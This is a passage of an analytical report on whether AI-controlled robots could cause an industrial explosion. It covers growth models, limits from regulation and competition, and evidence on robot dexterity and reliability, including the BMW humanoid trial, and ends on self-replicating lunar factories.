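Jones and Tonetti put weak links into a simulation of the American economy. In their model, automation speeds up research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth in income per person rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than on the old trend. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth starts at about 4 per cent and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income then becomes mathematically infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post replying to Jones, Bayesian Investor forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones expects.

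These results are weaker evidence against an industrial explosion than they appear, because the model holds investment at 20 per cent of output. At the start of the simulation, capital is worth 2.5 times a year's output, and 5 per cent of it wears out each year. Suppose that machines could suddenly do every task. Ignoring the cost of the robots and any later improvement in them, an economy that reinvested a fifth of its output would grow at

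0.2/2.5 − 0.05 = 3 per cent a year,

while one that reinvested everything would grow at

1/2.5 − 0.05 = 35 per cent a year,

and double in about two years. No economy is likely to reinvest everything, but the choice of 20 per cent rules out in advance much of the change that Binder, Davidson and Hadshar expect.

The simulation also covers the whole economy, including services that have little to do with making machines. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may need people for decades include sitting up with a confused dementia patient, teaching kindergarten, playing professional sport and rewiring a renovated building. Of these, only the rewiring closely resembles any of the work needed to mine materials and turn them into robots. A shortage of nurses could keep GDP growth low for decades while the output of steel and robots doubled every year or two. Binder likewise argues that whether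 AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters makes no difference to how fast physical production can grow. The weak links that matter to him are in mining, construction and manufacturing. He measures growth in physical output instead of GDP because he expects an industrial explosion to upend the prices that GDP is based on.

Trammell and Korinek state the general condition under which self-replicating machines would raise the growth rate. Capital has to become what economists call a gross substitute for labour, which means that the elasticity of substitution between the two must exceed 1. Today it is 1 or less. Extra machines without extra workers therefore soon add little, and growth depends on technology that makes workers more productive, at roughly 2 per cent a year. In the simplest case that meets the condition, robots can replace workers completely, and output is

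Y = AK + BL,

where K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers, B is what a worker produces, and A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If owners reinvest a share s of output and a share d of the machines wears out each year, growth approaches sA − d, however few workers there are.

Trammell and Korinek show that growth could become explosive if machines replaced people in making capital goods, even if consumer goods still needed human workers. They give no probability that this will happen. They argue that if machines that can do all work are possible at any price, rising wages will eventually make them profitable. But they warn against extrapolating from lists of today's jobs, since new technology has always created new tasks for people. So far they see few signs of a change. Growth isn't rising, language models have brought only modest gains in productivity,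 and there is little evidence in the supply chains for robots and computers of an explosion driven by capital goods. They add that an abrupt change is still possible, because in some models where AI automates research first, economic statistics give very little warning.

The best-known low forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu. Jones and Tonetti report his 2024 estimate that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year. Trammell and Korinek point out that both estimates cover AI's use in production but not its effect on research. Binder, who gives Acemoglu's result as about 1 per cent of American GDP over ten years, objects that it in effect assumes AI will stay at its 2023 capabilities.

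Those assumptions almost guarantee a small number. Jones and Tonetti calculate that even infinitely productive software, an industry with about 2 per cent of GDP, would raise output by only about 2 per cent if σ were 0.5. An AI that helps with a small share of existing tasks can't do much more. But AI can already do far more than it could in 2023, and according to Binder, researchers at the leading companies have largely stopped writing their own code. Acemoglu's figure may be a fair estimate of how much early chatbots would raise productivity, but it doesn't apply to robots that build robots.

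### Know-how and permission

An industry may be slow to use a machine even after someone has shown that it works, because some of the knowledge that keeps factories running has never been written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

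Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is valuable, and that a generally capable AI could work out the rest by reading and experimenting. Lee's example is also harsher than reality, since real firms would automate while their experts were still there to teach the machines. Clara Collier, who moderated the exchange, raised a harder problem. The incentive to automate a chip factory is strong, but the factory depends on thousands of obscure suppliers, and collecting training data for each of them may not be worthwhile. Cotra's answer again depends on general-purpose robots. If these robots have to learn each supplier's process by trial and error, they can't learn faster than the process runs.

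Safety rules can cause much longer delays. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes an argument by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that in fields where mistakes can do serious harm, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. One of their examples is a tool for detecting sepsis that did well in the developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. But a speaker in Epoch AI's podcast episode *AI in 2040* says that AI is spreading extraordinarily fast and that the expected obstacles haven't appeared. Binder notes that people have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted the personal computer or the internet. Most of this evidence is about software, which anyone can start using in minutes. An unmanned smelter needs land, a grid connection and a regulator's approval, so Starship's robots are probably a closer precedent.

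Binder argues that slow adoption would at worst delay an industrial explosion, and that a few years hardly matter when nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is true of a delay that happens once. A delay that affects every new mine and factory also lowers the growth rate. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, from Binder's technical series, includes a simple model in which new capital starts work only after a lag of τ years. An economy that would grow at a rate A without the lag grows at the rate g that satisfies

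g = A × e^(−gτ).

A stock that would double every year without a lag doubles every 2 years with a two-year lag, every 3.1 years with a five-year lag, and every 4.6 years with a ten-year lag. This is a pessimistic model of permits, because a firm can apply before it spends most of the money, and an industry that expects to grow can apply years ahead. A cap on the number of approvals would slow growth more. If the authorities allow ten new plants a year, industry grows by ten plants a year, however many robots are available to build more.

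*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* gives a central estimate of four to eight months for the doubling time, assuming that AI eliminates regulatory time entirely. According to Forethought's interview summary, doubling would still occur roughly every year even under heavy regulation. That depends on the kind of regulation, because rapid growth is possible under rules that raise costs by a fifth but not under a ban or a cap.

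### Whether anyone could afford to refuse

Binder doesn't think bans would last. If one American state kept the robots out, he argues, the factories would go to the state next door. If the United States refused and China didn't, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both refused, they would have to stop every other country from trying, and the incentive to try would always remain.

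The argument is persuasive for activities that can move almost anywhere, such as making robots, but a copper mine has to be where the copper is. A country that controls an essential input can also slow down other countries as well as itself. Cotra describes the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC as the bottleneck in making AI chips, whichever company designs them. Binder replies that many countries have enough raw materials for an enormous industrial base. Those materials would help in the long run, but a country that first had to build its own chip industry would face years of delay. During that time, the country that refused to supply it could negotiate or reverse its decision.

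The pressure to compete also depends on how fast industry can grow. If industry doubles every year, a two-year lead makes an economy four times as large as an otherwise equal rival. If it doubles every ten years, the same lead makes the economy only 15 per cent larger, and a government could give that up to please its voters. Competition would therefore reinforce rapid growth once it had begun, but it isn't evidence that rapid growth is possible. The pressure would be weakest in the early years, when factories were scarce and the gains still small.

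Governments have already shown that they will intervene. Binder mentions that the United States put export controls on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. It soon lifted them, which fits his view that restraint is hard to maintain. An AI model is far easier to control than a worldwide industry but also far easier to copy, and one episode isn't enough to tell which difference matters more.

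The argument from competition shows at most that some country would eventually allow automated industry to expand. The person who reposted Forethought's interview on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". That is a fair criticism of the growth calculation, which assumes that AI can do the work. Binder's case for the explosion's likelihood rests on separate, less precise arguments about robots and politics.

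### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about facts that people could measure.

- How many people does the chain from mine to chip factory still need, and how fast is that number falling? Cotra wants researchers to map the chain step by step, starting with how much of the physical work at TSMC and in power production machines already do.
- Do the remaining human tasks disappear together as robots become more general, or does each need its own engineering?
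- How long do robots work before they need repair, and at what cost? Both Cotra and Lee would watch how many humanoid robots factories make, and Lee would pay particular attention to cost and repairs. If robotics advanced rapidly but firms bought few humanoids, he would take it as a sign that people were still essential.
- Could the people whom robots displace do the remaining work, and would they move to where it was?
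- Do permits only add a wait that firms can plan around, or do they limit how much anyone can build?
- What share of output would the owners of automated industry reinvest?

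## Can AI-controlled robots do the manual work?

An AI that could do every job a person can do at a desk would still need machines to dig, weld, assemble and repair things. Binder argues that it could run such machines, because most of the bodies already exist or would take only ordinary engineering to build, and they just lack a competent controller. Critics think that hands, touch, durability and training data are separate problems that a better controller wouldn't solve. The disagreement matters because even a small share of work that still needs people can limit growth, as the previous section explained.

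### How much of the work needs hands

Binder first asked how much manual work there is. He took US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, and calculated what an economy would look like if it replaced its workers with robots and chips and made little except more of itself. Restaurants, hospitals and law firms would almost vanish, while construction, machinery and electrical equipment would dominate. He then broke the remaining occupations into tasks using O*NET, a US government database of what people do at work.

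More than half of these tasks need no body, because they are either unnecessary in such an economy or consist of paperwork, data collection and coordination that someone could do from home. Another 6 per cent involve operating vehicles and machines such as cranes, which an AI could control, and 8 per cent involve reading instruments and inspecting things. The other 33 per cent require movement and dexterity. About half of this manual work is done in factories, 32 per cent is done outdoors, and 18 per cent is installation, maintenance and repair.

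With fixed proportions and workers who all move to the remaining tasks, the previous section's formula, 1/h, gives the following limits for Binder's shares.

| Work that still needs people | Share of labour | Limit on growth |
|---|---|---|
| All manual work | 33% | 3 times |
| Outdoor work, installation, maintenance and repair | 16.5% | 6 times |
| Installation, maintenance and repair only | 6% | 17 times |
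| The "few percent" that Binder guesses would defeat today's machines, taken here as 3% | 3% | 33 times |

Automating every office and factory would therefore allow only a sixfold increase, or fewer than three doublings. Binder's case depends on robots that can also work outdoors and repair things.

### What teleoperation proves

People have long used remote control, or teleoperation, to do skilled work with machines in places too dangerous to enter. Binder infers from this that if a person with a camera view and a set of controls can make a robot do a job, the robot's body is good enough for that job, and an autonomous version lacks only the person's judgement. In one test by *The Wall Street Journal*, an operator in a virtual-reality headset made NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot from 1X, load a dishwasher, fetch a bottle from a fridge and fold laundry. A robot body that can fold one shirt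 can presumably fold others, although software that folds one shirt autonomously may still fail on the next.

The next step in the argument is that an AI able to do all remote work could learn to be the operator. People become passable at controlling an unfamiliar machine within hours and proficient within months, and Binder expects such an AI to do at least as well. A reader of *And then we get the robots*, an Inference Magazine essay that takes the opposite view, went further and wrote that after an intelligence explosion, all robotics would be no harder than teleoperated robotics. The reader's reason was that an AI that couldn't handle a new robot better than a person could would hardly count as the product of an intelligence explosion.

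The reasoning is sound for the tasks that operators have actually done, which are mostly light. Binder acknowledges that the recorded sessions include little use of tools and little forceful work, and that he has seen no humanoid dig or use a power tool. His explanation is that firms design these robots for homes, where safety matters more than strength, and he points out that industrial arms can lift up to 2,300 kilograms. This is plausible, but an arm bolted to a factory floor can't climb into a jammed rock crusher, and nobody has yet shown that a mobile robot can be strong, agile and affordable at once. Demonstrations that last a few minutes also can't show how soon a robot's joints wear out.

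### Can today's AI take the operator's place?

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested how well general-purpose language models can control robots. The study was by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and also included models from OpenAI and Google. Each model tried to use a simulated robot arm to do kitchen tasks such as "put the plate on the stove". After each movement, the model received camera images and force-sensor readings and chose the next movement. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 5.5 per cent of attempts, and many others never succeeded. No model got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor.

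The models are also too slow to control a real legged robot, which would need about 83 commands a second. They can produce one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, and the simulator paused while they generated each command. A fixed arm can wait between commands because it won't fall over.

The models did much better as supervisors. A specialised neural network turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements, while the language model chooses the instructions and when to override the network. The pair usually did worse than the specialised network alone, though the best supervisors came close to matching it. The strongest models helped on tasks that the network couldn't do alone.

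Binder expects robots to use a slow model for judgement and a fast one for movement, so these results fit his design. They also show that skill at computer work doesn't automatically carry over to controlling robots, since models that write good software still can't reliably move a plate. But Binder's claim is about an AI that can do all remote work, which none of these models can, and the newer models were clearly better than the older ones. Anthropic isn't a neutral judge of its own models, though a success rate of 5.5 per cent doesn't make them look good.

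### Hands and touch

An essay in Inference Magazine argues that robots would still have poor hands even with perfect software. An average man can lift at least 20 kilograms with each hand. The hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 can hold 9 kilograms, and the Shadow hand, which its makers call the most advanced five-fingered robotic hand in the world, can hold 4. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while the essay's two example robot hands have 17 and 94 sensors.

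Rodney Brooks, who once directed MIT's AI laboratory and helped create the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* that no amount of spending on training will make current humanoid designs dexterous. According to a profile in the Deccan Herald, he thinks the problem is the data. People have good ways to record and share images and language, but none for what their fingers feel, so a robot that learns from video doesn't get the touch information that human hands depend on.

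The best evidence against Brooks comes from 15 household challenges that the roboticist Benjie Holson published in September 2025. He chose tasks that he thought would require a sense of touch or better hands, such as turning a key in a lock. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson says he expected the hardest to take a year or more. Within months, the company Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of them with simple grippers and no force sensors. A camera near the fingers shows rubber bending or a knife pressing into bread, and the software infers the force from the images. To train the software, an operator guides the robot through the task hundreds of times, and a model learns to imitate the operator.

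Touch therefore matters less than Brooks supposed, at least for completing a task once. Completing it reliably is harder, and *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) puts the average success rate on these challenges at about 52 per cent. Holson warns that the robot might fail with a different table, lighting or sock, and that each step towards generality seems to take ten times as much data.

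Binder replies that most jobs don't need human hands. People with numb fingertips are clumsy but can still hold a full glass, and people who have lost an arm farm, weld and do construction work with a split hook, which is two rigid fingers worked by a cable. A machine can also carry its drill or welding torch directly on the arm instead of gripping it. The hook is a persuasive example because people have used their intelligence to make up for a crude gripper over years of real work, although they still feel some of the load through the arm and shoulder. Pras Velagapudi, the chief technology officer of the robot maker Agility Robotics, also told the Deccan Herald that general-purpose robots can be valuable without human-level dexterity.

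Better robot hands will need new hardware, and Inference Magazine doubts that AI could develop it by thought alone. The British research agency ARIA is funding several kinds of artificial skin and muscle. An AI could suggest materials and layouts, but someone would have to make them and test how well they withstand a month of hard use. Five successive designs, each tested for a month, would take at least five months, however intelligent the designer was. This is a serious objection to forecasts that robotics will be solved in weeks. It is a weaker objection to Binder's forecast, because he expects the designs to improve during a build-out that already takes several years.

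### What robots could do in early 2026

Rivière and Denain assessed robots for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI. They chose 14 tasks and looked for the best robot of any shape for each. They considered its success rate, speed and cost, and whether it could handle objects and places that weren't in its training. They excluded robots that follow a fixed script or a remote operator, which rules out most of the robots now working in factories. They assigned each task to one of five stages.

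| Stage | What it means | Industrial tasks | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have done only fragments of the task | Assembling flat-pack furniture | Cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab | Robots have some of the skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys | Cleaning a kitchen; watering plants; taking out the trash |
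| Validated in the lab | Robots have most of the skills in controlled settings | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | Folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Firms use robots in a few places | None | Delivering food; carrying a person through a building |
| Production deployment | Robots have proven commercial value | Picking varied items in a warehouse | Inspecting things underwater |

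Among the industrial tasks, robots did best at moving objects and worst at assembling them. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse robots pick items with more than 99 per cent reliability, and possibly 99.9 per cent. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, handles everything from books to bags of sweets at close to human speed and requests human help with items it can't handle. In the closest attempt at the furniture task, a robot at Berkeley positioned planks while a person did all the screwing. The robot could handle only one type of plank, and the last plank had special handles for it to hold. With cables, one research robot inserted rigid connectors every time but took 27 seconds over each. The battery maker CATL claims 99 per cent reliability at human speed with connectors on flexible cables, which would be more impressive if true. No robot had attempted to connect cables in the cramped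 inside of a PC.

This result is a difficulty for self-replication, because a system that builds machines has to assemble them. Assembly can be easier in a factory than in a living room, because parts can arrive in the same position every time and fixtures can guide them into place. Rivière and Denain found that robots work well where engineers can design the surroundings to suit them. That favours new factories over building sites.

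Robots were also typically three to ten times slower than people. Rivière and Denain don't consider this the main obstacle, since a robot can work 20 hours a day. That is 140 hours a week, or 3.5 times a worker's 40, so a robot that is 3.5 times slower does as much work as a person, and one that is ten times slower does about a third as much. But low speed would make a robot take much longer to pay for itself. Davidson and Hadshar expect a $100,000 robot to do so in five months, assuming it works at twice human speed. At a quarter of human speed, it would earn $30,000 a year and take more than three years.

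Much of the evidence behind the table comes from companies. Figure AI, a maker of humanoid robots, claimed the 95 per cent accuracy in package sorting based on its own uncut one-hour video. Independent tests can produce very different results. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found robots failing at roughly 88 per cent of household tasks, while Physical Intelligence reports 95 per cent success at folding T-shirts and shorts. Both figures can be true, since a company chooses which tasks to show.

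Such tests are scarce because they need real robots, or large simulations, and someone to reset the scene after every attempt. RoboArena spreads the work among volunteers, who compare two robot control programs at a time. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, a post on the blog It Can Think, reports that some teams signed up as evaluators but often left their assigned evaluations unfinished, and discusses this as a case of gaming the benchmark. Even without gaming, the comparisons only rank the programs, so the best one may still be too unreliable for a factory.

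### The trial at BMW

The most widely publicised factory trial of a humanoid took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in 2025. BMW Group reports that over ten months Figure AI's robot, Figure 02, helped produce more than 30,000 X3 cars. It picked up sheet-metal parts and placed them on a fixture for other robots to weld, moving more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours of operation. BMW was pleased with how quickly movements learned in the laboratory could be used in regular shifts.

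Figure's contribution to the 30,000 cars was to load three parts for each, one of the many jobs in building a car. In February 2025, Figure's founder, Brett Adcock, had said that a "fleet" of robots was performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. Del Rey (2025), in *Is the CEO of the heavily funded humanoid robot startup Figure AI*, checked this with BMW. A BMW spokesman said that only one robot was working at any given time, and that it was practising with parts outside production hours. It started on live production only later that spring, still doing the same single task.

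Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* lists three targets. The robot had to load its parts within 37 seconds and finish the whole cycle within 84 seconds, place all three parts correctly in more than 99 per cent of cycles, and get through each shift without anyone pausing or resetting it. These were the right things to measure, but Figure hasn't published the results, as Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) points out. BMW doesn't give a number for human interventions either, so outsiders can't tell how much help the robot needed.

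At three parts a cycle, the published totals of 90,000 parts and 1,250 hours work out to 30,000 cycles, or about one every 150 seconds. This doesn't prove that the robot missed its 84-second target, because it may have been waiting for the next car. Both companies mention ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. At that rate, 1,250 hours would take 25 weeks, a little over half of the ten months. Figure's account refers to six months of daily running.

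The trial provides little evidence about durability. Davidson and Hadshar's robot would need to work for about 2,500 hours to earn its price in five months. The BMW total is half that, and Assembly Magazine reports that two robots shared it. Figure describes hardware failures as minimal but gives no count. The forearm failed most often, and the company redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model, Figure 03. In *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, Torka announced for BMW that Figure 03 would sort parts into the order the assembly line needs in the next trial. It will have new hands with touch sensors and cameras in the palms. Figure's engineers evidently think the robot's body needs work as well as its software.

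### Why 99 per cent isn't enough

A robot that works 99 per cent of the time is out of action for 7.2 hours in a 30-day month. At 99.99 per cent, it is out of action for 4.3 minutes. The difference matters because many production lines stop when any one machine stops. If a line has 100 machines and each is available 99 per cent of the time, all of them are working together only 37 per cent of the time. If each is available 99.99 per cent of the time, that rises to 99 per cent. Factories can reduce the effect by keeping stocks of half-finished goods between machines, but this takes more space and capital.

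Long tasks have the same problem. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and a single failure ruins the job, then a 1,000-step job succeeds with probability p^1000.

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004%, or about 1 in 23,000 |
| 99.9% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 90% |
| 99.999% | 99% |

By this arithmetic, even the best warehouse robots would usually fail at assembling something complicated. But most failures don't ruin the job if someone notices them. Suppose that a robot detects and corrects a share r of its own mistakes. The success rate per step then rises to

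1 − (1 − p)(1 − r).

If p and r are both 99 per cent, this gives 99.99 per cent, and a 1,000-step job succeeds nine times in ten. Binder similarly says that a process that runs correctly 99.9 per cent of the time is good enough if an AI can recognise and deal with the exceptions. A more intelligent controller would probably help most with handling these exceptions. Berman and colleagues found that newer models were better at recognising when a proposed action would fail.

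How well a robot can recover from a mistake depends on the damage the mistake does. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, with 99.4 per cent success and no human help. That works out at about five bad folds, none of which mattered, because a badly folded napkin doesn't stop the robot from folding the next one. A stripped thread inside a gearbox is more serious, and a dropped ladle of molten steel is worse still.

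When the robot can't recover, a person has to step in, which brings back the shortage of workers. Suppose a robot performs 60 operations an hour and each failure it can't fix takes a person ten minutes. If 99 per cent of operations need no human help, one person can look after ten robots. At 99.9 per cent, one person can look after 100 robots, and at 99.99 per cent, 1,000. With a fixed number of people, each additional nine in that percentage allows ten times as many robots, which is about 3.3 doublings. An industry that doubled every year would need another nine roughly every three years and four months. Waymo, which Lee also cites as a precedent, had cars on the road in 2009, but Holson points out that he couldn't buy a ride until 2024.

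### Where the evidence is thinnest

Mining looks the most automated of the heavy trades, because Caterpillar and Komatsu have deployed thousands of trucks that haul ore without drivers. But hauling is a navigation task, which is the kind robots do best, and a truck can usually stop ten centimetres from the right spot without trouble, while an error that size would make a gripper miss its object. People still have to clear blocked crushers and replace torn conveyor belts. Rivière and Denain found that robots handle objects commercially only in controlled places, and mostly for simple tasks.

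Robots on building sites mostly do single steps such as demolition, surveying or bricklaying. Binder thinks the rest is coarse, heavy work that suits machines, and that nobody has built a general construction robot because no software was capable of running one. He may be right, but he admits he hasn't gone through the tasks one by one, so his conclusion is an engineer's impression. The ground, the weather and the half-finished building change every day, and Rivière and Denain found robots least dependable in such changing conditions.

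Computer-controlled machine tools already do the cutting in precision machining, but machinists still clamp the workpiece, replace worn tools, measure the result and work out why a part came out wrong. None of the 14 tasks in Rivière and Denain's assessment closely resembles this work. The BMW robot had to place its parts to within 5 millimetres, while machine tools commonly work to hundredths of a millimetre. A robot loading a machine tool wouldn't need that precision, because a well-designed clamp can pull a part into its exact position. An AI might be good at diagnosing faulty parts. But there is no published record of robots doing the whole job, shift after shift, on parts that change.

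The evidence that robots can do manual work is weakest for repair, which an industry needs to maintain itself. Breakdowns are irregular, and the faulty part is often in a cramped space behind something else. Binder thinks automation will lag longest where a mechanic has to work by feel, such as on a connector behind a flange or a screw inside a cabinet. Today's grippers have almost no sense of touch, and Physical Intelligence's workaround of watching objects bend fails where the camera can't see.

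Binder proposes redesigning the equipment so that every pump and motor comes out as a unit. A robot could then swap the unit, and the repair could be done at a workbench. Airlines and data centres already replace whole units in this way. The approach should work in new plants, but the first large generation of robots would have to be built using existing mines, smelters and chip factories, which were designed for human hands. Binder expects people to keep doing the most awkward jobs there during the build-out, with AI guiding them.

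## Can machines make all of their own parts?

No machine or small group of machines has ever made all of its own parts. Engineers have come close only in designs for factories that nobody has built. Actual devices have either made about half of their own parts or assembled copies of themselves from parts that people made. Factories that now advertise robots building robots also depend on parts made elsewhere.

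### NASA's lunar seed factory

A NASA team designed the lunar factory in *Replicating systems concepts* over ten weeks in the summer of 1980. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) published the team's full estimates in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*. A 100-tonne "seed" would land on the Moon, unpack itself over a year into a disc 120 metres across, and then turn lunar soil into another 100 tonnes of its own machinery each working year. The factory has eight subsystems.

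| Subsystem | Task | Estimated mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Transponders | Help mobile robots find their position | 1 |
| Paving robots | Melt soil into slabs for the factory floor | 12 |
| Mining robots | Dig, haul and level soil | 4.4 |
| Chemical processing | Extract elements and make chemicals | 15.3 to 76.4 |
| Parts fabrication | Cast and machine parts, make electronics | 0.1 to 20.4 |
| Assembly | Store parts, build and repair machines | 6.1 to 7.2 |
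| Central computer | Control the factory | 2.2 |
| Solar canopy | Supply electricity | 22 |
| Total | | 63 to 146 |

The team assumed the mass and the replication time rather than deriving them. It chose 100 tonnes partly because four Apollo missions could have landed about that much, and one year as a trial value. It then checked that its estimates for the subsystems were consistent with both. Its growth table allows two calendar years for each working year, which would suit a solar-powered factory that stops during the two-week lunar night. The estimate for the equipment that makes the parts is the most important one for closure and also the least certain, with the highest figure about 150 times the lowest.

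The team examined materials more thoroughly. For each chemical element, it calculated how many kilograms of soil the factory would have to process to build one kilogram of new factory:

R = O / (E × I),

where O is the element's share of the factory's mass, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which the team set at 93 per cent. Suppose that 1 per cent of the factory is copper. The lunar soil in the study contains about 14 parts per million of copper, so each kilogram of factory requires about 750 kilograms of soil. If the plant extracts every element from the same soil, the element with the highest R determines how much the robots have to dig.

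The team compared three possible compositions for the factory.

| Composition | Number of elements | Soil per kilogram of factory, for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| Everything US industry consumed in the mid-1970s | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| An average of the non-fuel minerals people use | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| The lunar design | 18 | 45 kg |

In all three cases, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil would supply more than 90 per cent of the material. Supplying all of it would require digging 10 to 1,000 times as much soil. Freitas and Gilbreath warn that a factory that extracted every element modern industry uses might need 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself.

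The lunar design avoids this by doing without most chemical elements. It has no copper, so its wires are aluminium insulated with spun basalt. It has no rare earths, and iron is its only magnetic material. Even so, assuming a trial value of 40 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory, the plant would need all of the 200 kilograms of hydrogen it obtained each year, including a 5 per cent allowance for losses, so one bad leak could stop replication. The hydrogen shortage now looks easier to solve, because later missions found ice at the lunar poles that contains hydrogen, carbon and nitrogen.

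A factory that has the right elements still has to turn them into parts. To prove that it could, someone would have to list every screw, spring and washer in it and show that it could make enough of each within a year. The team thought this would take tens of thousands of hours of work even for a very simple system, and offered only an argument that closure in parts was plausible. It did state the condition for success. Suppose that the first version of the factory contains P kinds of part, and that making each kind requires, on average, k further kinds in additional machines. The complete factory then contains

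P + kP + k²P + … = P/(1 − k)

kinds of part if k is less than 1, and the list never ends if k is 1 or more. Starting from 10,000 kinds of part, the total is 20,000 if k is 0.5, 100,000 if it is 0.9, and a million if it is 0.99. A design can therefore look nearly complete and still be a small fraction of what it would have to become.

This makes it hard to give the factory a single closure figure. In *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity*, Metzger (2016) puts it at 80 per cent, so a fifth of each new factory's mass would come from Earth. The 1980 team argued for virtually complete closure in materials. Neither estimate comes from a complete list of parts, and nor does the 90 to 96 per cent in the first section.

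### What imported parts cost a growing system

A closure of 96 per cent sounds almost complete, but it leaves a growing system with a growing bill. Suppose that a 100-tonne factory reaches it. Each copy then needs 4 tonnes of vitamins. Ten doublings turn one factory into 1,024, so the system builds 1,023 copies and imports

1,023 × 4 = 4,092 tonnes,

or about 41 times the mass of the original seed. Half of this goes into the last doubling alone.

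Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, assume that launching a kilogram into low Earth orbit costs $10,000, and that landing one kilogram near the Moon's poles requires four in orbit. On those assumptions, the launches needed to land 4,092 tonnes of vitamins there would cost about $164 billion. With the cheaper rockets they expected, at $1,500 to $2,400 a kilogram, the launches would cost $25 billion to $39 billion.

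Metzger and colleagues propose a way to avoid both a heavy seed and permanent imports. Their first set of machines weighs only 7.7 tonnes and consists of five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers, three humanoid robots and power equipment. This set can't copy itself. Operators on Earth would use it to make cruder and heavier machines, which would then make better ones. After about six generations, the industry could make everything it needed. Metzger and colleagues compare this with starting from the machines of the 1700s and working up to modern ones with the knowledge people already have.

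| Generation | Mass compared with the same machine from Earth | Electronics made on the Moon | Main imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | None | Complete machines |
| 2 | 2.5 times | None | Boxes of electronics, robots |
| 2.5 | 2.5 times | Crude components | Boxes of electronics, robots |
| 3 | 1.5 times | 90% | Chips; motors, cameras and sensors for robots |
| 4 | 1 | 95% | Chips |
| 5 | 1 | 99% | Very little |
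| 6 | 1 | 100% | Nothing |

The slower version of the plan requires landing 12 tonnes from Earth on the Moon over about 20 years, and ends with an industry of 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots. The faster version, in which the machines work at full speed throughout, requires landing 41 tonnes and ends with an industry of as much as 40,000 tonnes, with up to 100,000 robots.

Metzger and colleagues found that these launch masses are possible only if the lunar industry makes its own chips. Otherwise imports grow exponentially with the industry, and within a few decades even tiny chips cost too much to launch. In their list of first-generation equipment, electronics account for about 390 kilograms of the 7.7 tonnes, or 5 per cent. At that share, an industry of 40,000 tonnes would contain 2,000 tonnes of electronics, nearly 50 times the total mass that the faster plan lands on the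 Moon.

The plan doesn't show that robots could make the chips. The percentages in the table are targets that Metzger and colleagues entered into a spreadsheet, and they say growth would have to slow if the industry missed them. They set aside 80 tonnes of construction equipment for building dust-free laboratories. They also expect that after a couple of decades of progress, robots will build lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, as easily as people do. One of ASML's newest lithography machines weighs about 150 tonnes, almost as much as the whole lunar industry in the slower version.

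Metzger and colleagues would settle for much cruder chips, which is reasonable for controlling a pump or a furnace. An industry that AI directs also needs chips good enough to run the AI, unless the AI runs elsewhere and sends instructions by radio. The timetable is also optimistic. The faster version assumes each printer produces half a kilogram of parts an hour, at least three times as fast as the commercial printers of the time. At the speed of those printers, each generation might have to work for ten years instead of two before the next was ready. To speed this up, they suggest casting most parts in moulds.

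Another approach is to send all the vitamins at the start. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (Jensen, 2023) describes a single rocket that carries four robots, a base station and several thousand circuit boards to an asteroid. The robots make legs, frames and simple tools from the asteroid and put the boards into their copies. In Jensen's simulation, they build 3,000 robots and more than 23,500 other pieces of equipment, and turn the asteroid into the frame of a space station in 12 years. This approach suits a project with a definite end, because the robots can keep working after the boards run out but can't make more copies of themselves.

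### Why the last few per cent is hard

The parts that a replicator would import tend to be small, and many of them need an industry of their own.

- A ball bearing needs hard steel with very few impurities, carefully controlled furnaces, grinding machines that work to about a thousandth of a millimetre, and instruments accurate enough to check the result.
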